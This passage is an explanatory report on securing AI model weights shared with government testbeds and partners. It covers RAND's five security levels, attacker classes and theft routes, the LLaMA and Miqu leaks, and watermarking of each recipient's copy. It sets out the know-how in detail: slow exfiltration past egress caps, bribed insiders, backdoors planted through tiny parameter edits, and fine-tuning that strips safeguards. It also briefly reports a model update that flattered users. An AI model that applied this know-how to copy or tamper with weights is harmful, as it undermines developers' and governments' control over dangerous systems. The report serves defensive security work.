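# Protecting AI model weights in government testbeds and shared partner environments

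## What model weights are and what changes when they are shared

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The developer stores them as files, which anyone with sufficient access can copy and run elsewhere. The companies that develop the most capable models mostly keep these files private, but some also let government laboratories, testing institutes, contractors and universities work with the models. Each arrangement raises the question of who holds the files and who could take them.

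California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives a legal definition of a weight that is close to the technical one: a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, also distinguishes a model from a system. The model is the trained network, with its architecture and weights, and the system is something larger that contains the model. Many safeguards, such as filters that screen users' requests, belong to the system, so a person who copies only the weights does not get those safeguards.

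### How large the files are

Developers of closed models rarely publish file sizes, so the best figures come from models whose weights anyone may download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with one trillion parameters, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (Willison, 2025) lists the download as 958.52 GB. A year later the company released Kimi K3, which *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists as 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 TB. The parameter count nearly tripled but the files grew by only a little over 60 per cent, because K3 takes up a little more than half a byte per parameter and K2 almost one byte. Most of that difference comes from the number format. NVIDIA lists K3's weights as MXFP4, which stores each number in roughly four bits.

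Large files help a defender because they are slow to move and easier to notice in transit. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, took as a working assumption that unauthorised copying of frontier models should be easier to monitor or prevent because the models run to terabytes. This advantage is limited. K3 would fit on a single portable drive, and an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second would carry it out of a building in about three and a half hours. An egress limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time. With a limit of 10 GB a day, the same transfer would take 156 days. More compact number formats shorten that time, so a cap that suits one model may be too loose for the next.

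### Why nobody can undo a theft

RAND focused on weights rather than training data or source code because the weights hold the result of nearly everything a developer spends on a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need computing power, data and training methods to reproduce such weights. Someone who stole them would need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is the layout of the network before training begins. It contains far less information than the weights, so an engineer can memorize it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

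The copy then runs on the thief's machines, where the developer cannot see what anyone asks of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens after a developer publishes weights, and most of it also applies to stolen weights because the holder has the same files. External filters are trivial to switch off. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so making a model resistant to tampering only increases the effort required. They also compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not roll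 back gpt-oss-120b in this way because it had released that model for download.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published weights, potentially without any of the mitigations. As one such mitigation, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before releasing them and reported that the altered versions stayed below its high-capability thresholds. A developer has less reason to run that test on a model it does not plan to release. However, a thief may well keep the copy secret, in which case fewer people would have it than after a public release.

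Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open weights that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 2026, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signatories argue that the benefits justify releasing weights anyway.

Keeping the weights private does not by itself keep a model's safeguards intact. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that many companies sell fine-tuning as an online service, and that customers can damage safeguards there too. It cites an experiment in which as few as ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards of a model accessed through OpenAI's interface. But a company that hosts its model can inspect the training examples, delete the altered model and close the customer's account.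 It can do none of this when the copy is on someone else's computer.

### Three ways to share a model

Custody of a model means physical or administrative control over a copy of its weights. A model can be shared without sharing custody, and the three common arrangements differ mainly in who has custody.

| Arrangement | Who has custody | Who can copy the weights | Whether access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
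| Hosted access | The developer, or a cloud host acting for it | Staff with sufficient privileges at whichever organisation runs the model | Yes: the host closes the account |
| Work inside an environment that the holder controls | The holder | The holder's administrators, and a visitor if the controls fail | Yes: the holder ends the session, though exported results stay out |
| Transfer of a copy | The recipient, while the developer keeps its own copy | The recipient's administrators and anyone they admit | Only if the recipient deletes or returns every copy |

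Hosted access means using a model through an interface while the weights stay with whoever runs it. Ordinary chatbots work this way, and so do APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends requests. This protects the weights but restricts what a government tester can examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is often limited to an API and remains at the developer's discretion. The developer can cut off a thief's access, but it can also change the model during a test. Evaluators also run into problems they cannot diagnose from outside, such as a provider switching to a weaker model under heavy load without telling them.

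Deeper work requires access to the model's internals. Researchers may want to record activations, the intermediate values that a model computes on the way to an answer, or alter them and watch what changes. They can do this without taking custody of the weights if their code runs where the weights already are. Tinfoil (2026), which sells such a service, describes tests inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can prove cryptographically which program it is running. By the company's account, the weights never leave the enclave, and the auditor receives only the results of a computation that both sides agreed on beforehand. The guarantee depends on what counts as a result. Recorded activations are data about the model's internals, so the design also restricts and monitors exports.

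*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access for outside evaluators. The highest, "white-box" access, opens up the model's internals and would probably give the most accurate results, but at the start of 2026 outside evaluators had not yet piloted it on closed models.

Transferring a copy of the weights gives the recipient the complete model. Its engineers can study the model offline, fine-tune it and run it on a network with no outside connection, which is the whole purpose of the transfer for some government work. After the handover, the developer has no technical control over the copy and must rely on a contract, which can require deletion, restrict who sees the files and extend the same duties to subcontractors. The contract can provide for penalties after a breach, but enforcing it won't retrieve the file,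 and the developer has no dependable way to confirm that a recipient has deleted every backup.

Real arrangements do not always fit one row of the table. A developer can place encrypted weights on a customer's hardware and release the decryption key only to approved software. The customer then holds the disks, but the developer still controls how the weights are used. A cloud host can have physical control of machines that only the developer's staff may administer. This matters most for testbeds and partner environments, either of which may or may not contain the weights. A testbed is a computing environment, run by or for a government, in which people test AI models or use them for research. A partner environment is any set of systems, run by an organisation other than the developer, through which people use or store a model.

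### Four harms that need separate names

Theft of weights means taking a copy without the right to have it. The thief may be an outside hacker or an employee who had access to the files but no permission to take them. Exfiltration is the security term for moving weights or other protected data out of the environment where they belong, whoever does it.

An authorised holder can leak model weights, without anyone breaking in, by passing on a copy or leaving it exposed, whether from conviction or carelessness. The distinction between leaks and theft explains why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, even though in 2024 RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

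Someone who gains unauthorised use of a hosted model, by obtaining a password or bypassing an access rule, can question the model but does not get a copy of its weights. The answers may do harm, but the host can read its logs and end the access. However, a patient user can build an imitation from the answers through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, even though the original weights stay with the host.

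An attacker can tamper with a model's weights without moving them. They can, for example, plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports a controlled experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted one by altering about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. Ordinary testing may well miss such a change. The same article summarises guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recipients to check a cryptographic signature before they test the model's behaviour, to confirm that the file matches the one the developer published. The advice applies equally to a laboratory that receives private weights from a company.

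Under SB 53, a developer's duties depend on these distinctions. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This covers theft, leaks and tampering, but not misuse of a hosted account. The duty to report is narrower, because unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that injured no one would not qualify under that clause. Lending a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the loan does not by itself require a transparency report under the law.

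### Insiders, including careless ones

Encryption and locked servers keep unauthorised people from the weights, but they protect much less against people whose work requires access. An insider threat involves both authorised access and harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, which includes former employees.

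Insiders can cause harm without intending to. CISA separates negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from accidental ones, who might send a sensitive document to a mistyped address or open an infected attachment. Malicious insiders act for gain or out of grievance, and some collude with outsiders. *Insider threat*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers unwitting harm, but only harm to the security of the United States. An engineer who carelessly exposes a company's weights fits CISA's general definition, but fits NIST's only if the exposure harms US security, which depends on what the model can do and who obtains it.

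CISA's guide also covers outside contractors and vendors with access to an organisation's systems. The number of outsiders with access grows when a developer shares weights. A system administrator at a partner laboratory can copy the files, even though the developer may never have employed or vetted that person.

### The US security vocabulary

U.S. rules for protecting information depend mostly on the kind of information and who owns the system that holds it. None of the following terms was invented for model weights.

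NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as access rules and supply-chain checks. Federal agencies select controls from it to protect their own information systems. NIST SP 800-171 is a shorter set of requirements for organisations outside the federal government, such as contractors and universities, that hold controlled unclassified information. These requirements usually apply through a contract.

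Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires to be protected. Weights that a company trains for its own business do not qualify merely because they are valuable.

Classified networks and facilities handle information whose disclosure could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know can access them, and the networks are kept separate from the public internet.

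A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, lets a federal laboratory do joint research with a company, university or other outside partner. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. The agreement sets many of the rules for how each side must handle what the other contributes, which can include a copy of a model.

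## RAND's five security levels for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) starts from the attacker, whereas the US rules start from the kind of information. Sella Nevo and five co-authors sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how likely each class is to succeed with each method. They then described five grades of protection, SL1 to SL5, one for each class.

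By the time RAND's report came out, AI companies had begun to publish safety policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but the policies did not specify the measures. Outsiders had no common way to judge whether a company's security was good enough, or against which attackers. The report covers theft, copying and imitation of weights, but not tampering or the misuse of hosted accounts.

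### How the team reached its estimates

The team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, official documents and accounts of real break-ins.

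The team normally listed an attack only if it found a case of someone using it against a real system. It made an exception for attacks that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, including several specific to AI. It also made an exception for a few advanced methods that states use, because several experts testified to cases that were not public.

The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. They reviewed draft scores, objected to some and debated them in workshops. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with only basic protection. "Success" means the attack brings the attacker closer to the weights, though the attacker may still need other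 attacks to get the file out.

The team first used these scores to place each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the relevant attack. It then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation, so the scores alone do not determine the final levels.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. Each one has a security level with the same number.

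| Class | People and time | Budget | Head start | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million for the outside group | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
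| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

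The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several rows. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a developer is safe from a particular state therefore depends on how badly that state wants its model.

RAND groups lone employees with crime syndicates in OC3, even though a lone employee has little money and few tools, because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment. The measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets.

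### The 38 attacks

The team divided the attacks into nine categories. The first four are mostly conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing the main defences. Another category covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation and model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers. The remaining four are unusual access to data or networks (such as through wiretaps or stray electromagnetic signals), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Physical intrusion ranges from using a $180 USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip to a military takeover of the building.

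| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using an additional, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a software flaw in the access-control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing an employee or otherwise winning cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
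| Gaining leverage over the whole organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

RAND counts eight attacks that score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 but higher for states, although a summary figure in the same report shows about a dozen. One of these attacks is planting a job candidate, which a company that prepares only for criminals may never consider.

Additional copies are the most relevant entry for weights that a developer shares. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups kept in a less protected environment. In another case, someone stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million veterans and service members. Even excellent protection of the main database would not have prevented either breach. Many of the 38 attacks are likewise separate routes to the weights, so extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

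### What each level requires

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

SL1 should stop amateurs, and a company meets much of it by using modern devices and a standard cloud provider. Staff use multifactor authentication, the company encrypts the weights as best it can, and a log records which account opened them and when. Access depends on a small number of job roles. Few of these measures target insiders, whom the company trusts to keep sensitive files on its own systems.

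SL2 should stop most professional opportunists, meaning hackers who put in moderate effort or choose targets indiscriminately. A company at this level keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and holds the decryption keys in a dedicated system. It logs every sensitive action in a record that nobody can edit, and searches its network for stray copies of the weights. An outside firm tests the defences. The entire relevant development team may still have access. RAND states that SL2 does not cover insider threats, which it counts among the biggest risks for a system at this level.

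SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, and the measures against insiders account for many of its additions:

- The company stores weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and employees cannot make further copies for themselves.
- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with capped output, at most 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies.
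- Everyone who works with the weights does so through a hardened interface, which makes copying difficult.
- Changes to sensitive code require two-party authorisation, a rule that a second person must approve the action.
- An insider-threat programme checks the background of every employee, rescreens those with sensitive access every six months and trains staff to report worrying behaviour.
- A well-funded outside "red team", which attacks the system to test it, receives the design, the code and an employee's credentials so that it can play the insider.

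The hardened interface can take three forms. The security team can certify services that are hard to abuse, such as one that accepts and returns only text. It can let researchers run any code on a secure server but cap how much output leaves it. Or it can give engineers free use of the weights inside a room with no outside connections, where nobody may bring storage devices in or out. RAND warns that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, meet none of these conditions because they give the user the full weights. Outside evaluators who want the deepest access would often need the same software.

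SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. Software safeguards no longer suffice at the most critical points, so the company must build limits into hardware. It keeps the weights in physically separate installations and caps the total data that can leave them over all network connections, for example at 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. It also uses confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside a secure enclave. RAND included this although it judged the technology for AI chips not yet ready for production in 2024. To guard against insiders, SL4 adds integrity tests and a screening programme comparable to the US one for people who work with nuclear weapons.

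SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states prioritise. The weights stay on a completely isolated network except in production use, and their protection must equal what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Armed guards watch the site, and nobody works on the system alone. RAND wrote that no one could achieve SL5 at the time and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. A draft standard has since tried to specify detailed controls for the level.

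The cost rises steeply at the higher levels. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger, and SL4 for about 100 people. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. A layer counts as independent only if the company believes it would hold after all the others had failed.

### A bribed employee at each level

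An engineer with read access who is paid to smuggle out a copy of the weights may not know whom she is working for, or even recognise the payment as a bribe. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target's beliefs. For example, the recruiter might tell an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a plan to slow it down.

At SL1, nothing reliably prevents a user with legitimate access from stealing the weights. Encryption does not help because the user is allowed to use the decrypted file. Someone who has a reason to check the log may be able to identify the thief afterwards.

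SL2 makes her more likely to get caught. She cannot keep the weights on her laptop without breaking a rule, the company may find an unauthorised copy on its network, and she cannot erase her entries from the log. She has her own hardware key, so stronger login rules do not stop her. She could still copy the weights quickly and get them out of the building before anyone reacts.

SL3 stops the simple version of the attack by taking away her read access. She could ask for an authorised copy, but several people must approve each one, including a senior executive. She could rewrite the interface to release the weights, but a second person must approve the change and security staff must review it. If she works in the isolated room, she has to smuggle out a storage device.

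Her remaining option is to remove the weights slowly through the capped server. RAND suggests, as an example, a limit of 1 GB of output per researcher per month, which would make removing a one-terabyte model take about 83 years. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at least ten times smaller, because a thief could store the numbers less precisely or take only some of them. At a tenth of the size, the theft would still take more than eight years, and automated monitoring might detect it much sooner.

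A state agency has more options, such as bribing one employee, hacking another's computer, and using both accounts to propose and approve a malicious change overnight. SL4 counters this with a compulsory delay, such as 24 hours, during which other staff can see the change and block it. The hardware cap limits how much data can leave through any network connection, even if the software would allow more. Bribing two employees would not get the agency into the server room, because no individual or pair can enter without further approval.

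At SL5, several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network. For models in production, RAND proposes tamper-proof devices that can run and fine-tune a model but have no function for exporting it. An attacker using bribery would then have to corrupt several people at once or find a flaw in the device. Attackers might also use threats, which RAND gives the same feasibility scores as bribery, so SL5 adds physical protection and counterintelligence support for executives and staff who handle sensitive material.

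### Copies that someone else holds

RAND wrote for developers and did not work through the case of a government laboratory that receives a copy of the weights, but its definitions imply that the security levels cover that copy too. A security level describes a system, and RAND counted "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model, among the five settings where weights need protection. The SL3 rule on interfaces and the SL5 rule on isolated storage both apply to all copies.

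A level therefore has to hold everywhere the weights are. If a developer keeps its copy at SL4 and a partner keeps another at SL2, a thief only has to defeat SL2. The developer can truthfully say that its own systems meet SL4, even though the weights are only protected to SL2.

The benchmarks are less clear about whether a partner may have the weights at all. SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, but it also requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material, including weights, to match the developer's security. A developer could reconcile these rules by admitting a partner only if it treats the partner's systems as part of its own protected system. It would then need a way to check compliance and a flow-down term in the contract, which passes security duties on to subcontractors and collaborators. The developer and partner would also have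 to settle whose administrators fill the 20 places for people who can copy the weights.

Under SL4, which is stricter, developers adopt a clear policy of never giving third parties access to the weights or the installation that protects them. Read literally, this rules out giving a national laboratory a readable copy, however well guarded the laboratory is. A tamper-proof device of the kind proposed for SL5 would get around this, because the laboratory could house the device without being able to read the weights inside.

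In a commercial cloud, SL3 requires machines that the developer does not share with other customers and a network reserved for sensitive data. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware, and the RAND team doubted that any cloud provider's standard service could meet the SL4 requirements.

Attackers can also use a partnership to gain access. In one of RAND's examples of leverage over an organisation, an investor promotes a collaboration with another institution, which then gains legitimate access. The developer might never realise what had happened. In a more ordinary failure, attackers breached the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential stolen from a subcontractor, affecting tens of millions of records from background checks.

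### Algorithmic insights

A developer that protects its weights can still lose the knowledge that went into them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the RAND framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who obtained the right methods could save years of work.

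The new report keeps the same five classes of attacker, identifies 44 attacks in nine categories and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. These levels supplement the levels for weights rather than replace them, partly because someone with access to the weights can infer some of the methods used to develop them. A developer may still choose different levels for the two, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

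Know-how is harder to contain than model weights because it is spread across source code, documents, chat messages and the memories of many employees. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on an important idea, so egress limits are almost useless for protecting ideas this easy to share.

The likely thieves also change when the target is insights rather than weights. In the 2024 scores, every form of human intelligence rated 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker. But participants in the new study rated such methods highly feasible for all five classes when the target was insights. An employee may give away a technique at a conference or over dinner, even with no spy present.

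The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information, people and systems so that fewer employees know a complete method. Compartmentalisation begins at ISL2 and becomes stricter at each level. ISL3 adds formal data classification, insider-threat controls and divided networks. At ISL4 and ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues foresee isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. These rules would interfere with everyday research much more than locking a server does. They leave each organisation to decide which insights justify such rules.

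The difference also matters for outside access, because a visiting researcher who never has custody of the weights may still learn how the developer trained the model.

### How much weight the levels can bear

The feasibility scores are informed opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND's team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the published figures a conceptual "center of mass", not an average. Experts agreed most on conventional hacking and on the three weaker classes of attacker. They differed much more on state attackers, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers and human intelligence, the threats that separate SL4 and SL5 from the lower levels. Opinions on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously impossible.

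In defence of its estimates, the team says it tied them to evidence where it could. It overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise. It also argued that relying on known incidents alone would be worse, because the most capable attackers often stay hidden for years and most of their operations never become public. For that reason, it thought its scores were more likely to understate the threat than to exaggerate it. Understatement is also more likely because the analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. The team concedes that a developer will find it much harder to protect weights from intelligence services that use state power on their own soil.

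The rule that links scores to levels also doesn't account for repeated attempts. An attack with a score of 1 can have a 15 per cent chance of success, and the matching level need not include a defence against it. Ten independent attempts at 15 per cent would have about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. *Securing AI Model Weights* acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but its levels describe protection against one operation at a time, and a well-known AI company should expect many operations.

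Some of RAND's numbers are only illustrative, and they are not always consistent. RAND suggests that the capped server at SL3 might release data equal to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, but also suggests a limit of 1 GB a month for each of up to 50 accounts, which comes to 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model per year. SL5 allows the same 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network, so the protection there comes mainly from the people who review each transfer. A developer would have to calculate its own limits. Some experts considered such caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Experts were also divided on whether a developer must limit access to the low tens of people.

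A company can complete a list of security measures and still overlook a weakness that is not on it. *Securing AI Model Weights* acknowledges this risk and describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND meant security teams to adapt them. This flexibility makes a developer's claim to meet a level harder to verify, because someone has to judge whether the developer's alternatives are as good as the original measures.

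The experts disagreed most over whether anyone can keep a file in regular use from a leading state. A few believed that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There is evidence for the second view. Researchers have found 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks, all with suspected links to states, and one expert told RAND that classified networks had unintended communications about 300 times a year. A commercial model is even harder to isolate because it must answer customers online all day.

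*Securing AI Model Weights* argues that off-the-shelf products and standard practice cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely" stop the matching attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Its proposal for protecting production models depends on a tamper-proof device that would limit access to the weights to a few fixed operations. RAND's researchers knew of no working example in 2024 and left open how chips would share weights during training.

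As a precedent, they cite the heavily guarded keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose digital signatures are used to verify the identity of websites. The precedent is imperfect, because in 2011 an intruder used a reseller's account to get into one such authority, Comodo, and became able to issue false certificates. The authors acknowledge that their device would have a similar weakness, since it would not protect a model against someone who abused its legitimate interfaces.

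## Leaks through partners: LLaMA, Miqu and Claude Mythos Preview

Between 2023 and 2026, three developers lost some control over models they had shared with outsiders. Copies of Meta's LLaMA and of an early Mistral model ended up on public websites, and a small group of enthusiasts reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. The public evidence in these three cases points to people outside the developer, although employees have also taken secrets from AI companies.

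### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta offered researchers the weights to download, whereas Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through a consumer product or an API. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories, under a non-commercial licence focused on research.

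Everyone Meta approved therefore had custody of a complete copy, and only the licence restrained them.

The weights were public within about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, when someone posted a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of the file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's public code page. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which does not make clear whether an approved researcher passed on a copy or someone obtained one under false pretences.

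Meta defended its release strategy and sent takedown requests to websites. GitHub, a code-hosting site, told one user that Meta considered his copy an unauthorised distribution, and his repository went offline. The requests did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Users soon ran the largest model on a single Nvidia A100 chip and the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. A 4chan user built a chatbot from LLaMA that others prompted to produce hate speech. He said that he had downloaded his copy legitimately, which would mean that Meta's approval process had not kept the model from him.

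US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the LLaMA leak on 6 June 2023. They considered the leak predictable and wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and what technical and administrative safeguards it had used to prevent a leak. They also asked whether Meta had considered providing access through an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment run by Meta.

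Meta relied on selecting recipients and on the licence they accepted, and neither prevents copying. An API or a restricted environment would have kept the weights with Meta, but would have limited the research somewhat.

#### Whether the leak did more good than harm

Some people welcomed wide access to LLaMA, however it came about. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that small developers and members of the public would now do useful scientific and commercial work with the model. It accepted that people would also use such models for spam, scams and propaganda, but said that two earlier open models, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, had so far done significantly more good than harm. The senators partly agreed, writing that access to a full model allows research that closed systems do not, and that keeping AI expertise in a few companies could stifle competition.

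A leak is a poor way to obtain these benefits because the people who respect the licence gain the least. Stanford researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, producing a model called Alpaca. They withheld its weights while they talked to Meta, although anyone less scrupulous could already use the leaked LLaMA files. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected to wide distribution in any form. He wrote that nobody knew the full capabilities of these models, so each further copy raised the odds that someone would discover a dangerous capability.

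The limited early evidence favoured the optimists. Three months after the leak, the senators could cite automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that had given incorrect and troubling answers, but the rest of their case concerned what spammers and criminals might do. However, a good outcome with LLaMA is weak evidence about a model that can find and exploit software flaws, so the argument has to be made again for each generation of models.

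Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices. Meta later produced Llama 2, which Mistral used to build Miqu, the next model to leak.

### Miqu

Mistral, an AI company in Paris, had made its name with openly released models. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An anonymous 4chan user posted a link to them the same day. VentureBeat reported that the notes with the files specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and that users wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Another user noticed that Miqu's answers in Russian were worded identically to those of Mistral-Medium, one of the company's newer models. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since Mistral had previously released a model by torrent.

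Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post on X, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduced. He attributed it to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", who had released a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B. Mensch did not describe the leak as accidental, although Dataconomy did.

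The leaked Miqu files were quantised, meaning that each weight was stored in fewer bits. The repository page *miqu-1-70b*, by miqudev, lists three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. A model with 70 billion parameters would take about 140 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, so even the largest leaked file used only about five and a half bits per weight. Early testers still ranked Miqu at or above Mistral's best open model. An egress limit of 10 GB a day would have delayed the smallest file by less than three days.

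#### Whether Mistral could trace the copy

Within days of the upload, Mensch knew that a customer's employee had leaked the model, and he said that the copy carried a watermark. He did not say that the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. A developer can put the same mark in every copy, which identifies only the model's maker, or a different mark in each, which also identifies the recipient. Mensch did not specify which kind Mistral had used. With only a few early customers, the company could also have found the source by asking them.

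Mistral's response was mild. Mensch left the files alone and proposed an edit, titled *Might consider attribution*, to the page that described them. The files were still there about ten months later. He named neither the customer nor the employee, and he said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the company may have seen little left to protect. A developer whose best current model had leaked might react very differently.

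Mistral has not published its contract with the customer, so the terms on copying are unknown, but an employee was able to take the files out of the customer's systems. RAND's SL3 forbids such copying, but the rule would have helped only if the customer had also followed it.

### How marking each recipient's copy works

A developer that gives each recipient a slightly different copy can later compare a leaked file with its records to find out whose copy it was. The idea predates large language models. *DeepMarks* (2018) proposed writing a different string of bits into the weights of each user's copy. It also identified the main danger, that several users might compare or combine their copies to erase the marks.

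Early watermarking methods needed extra training for every copy, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to avoid this. A model's weights can be put in many different orders without changing what the model does, and the choice of order can encode a message.

Their method is easiest to see in a feed-forward block, one of the repeating parts of a language model. In its simplest form, the block turns an input h into an output with two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂:

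output = ReLU(h W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

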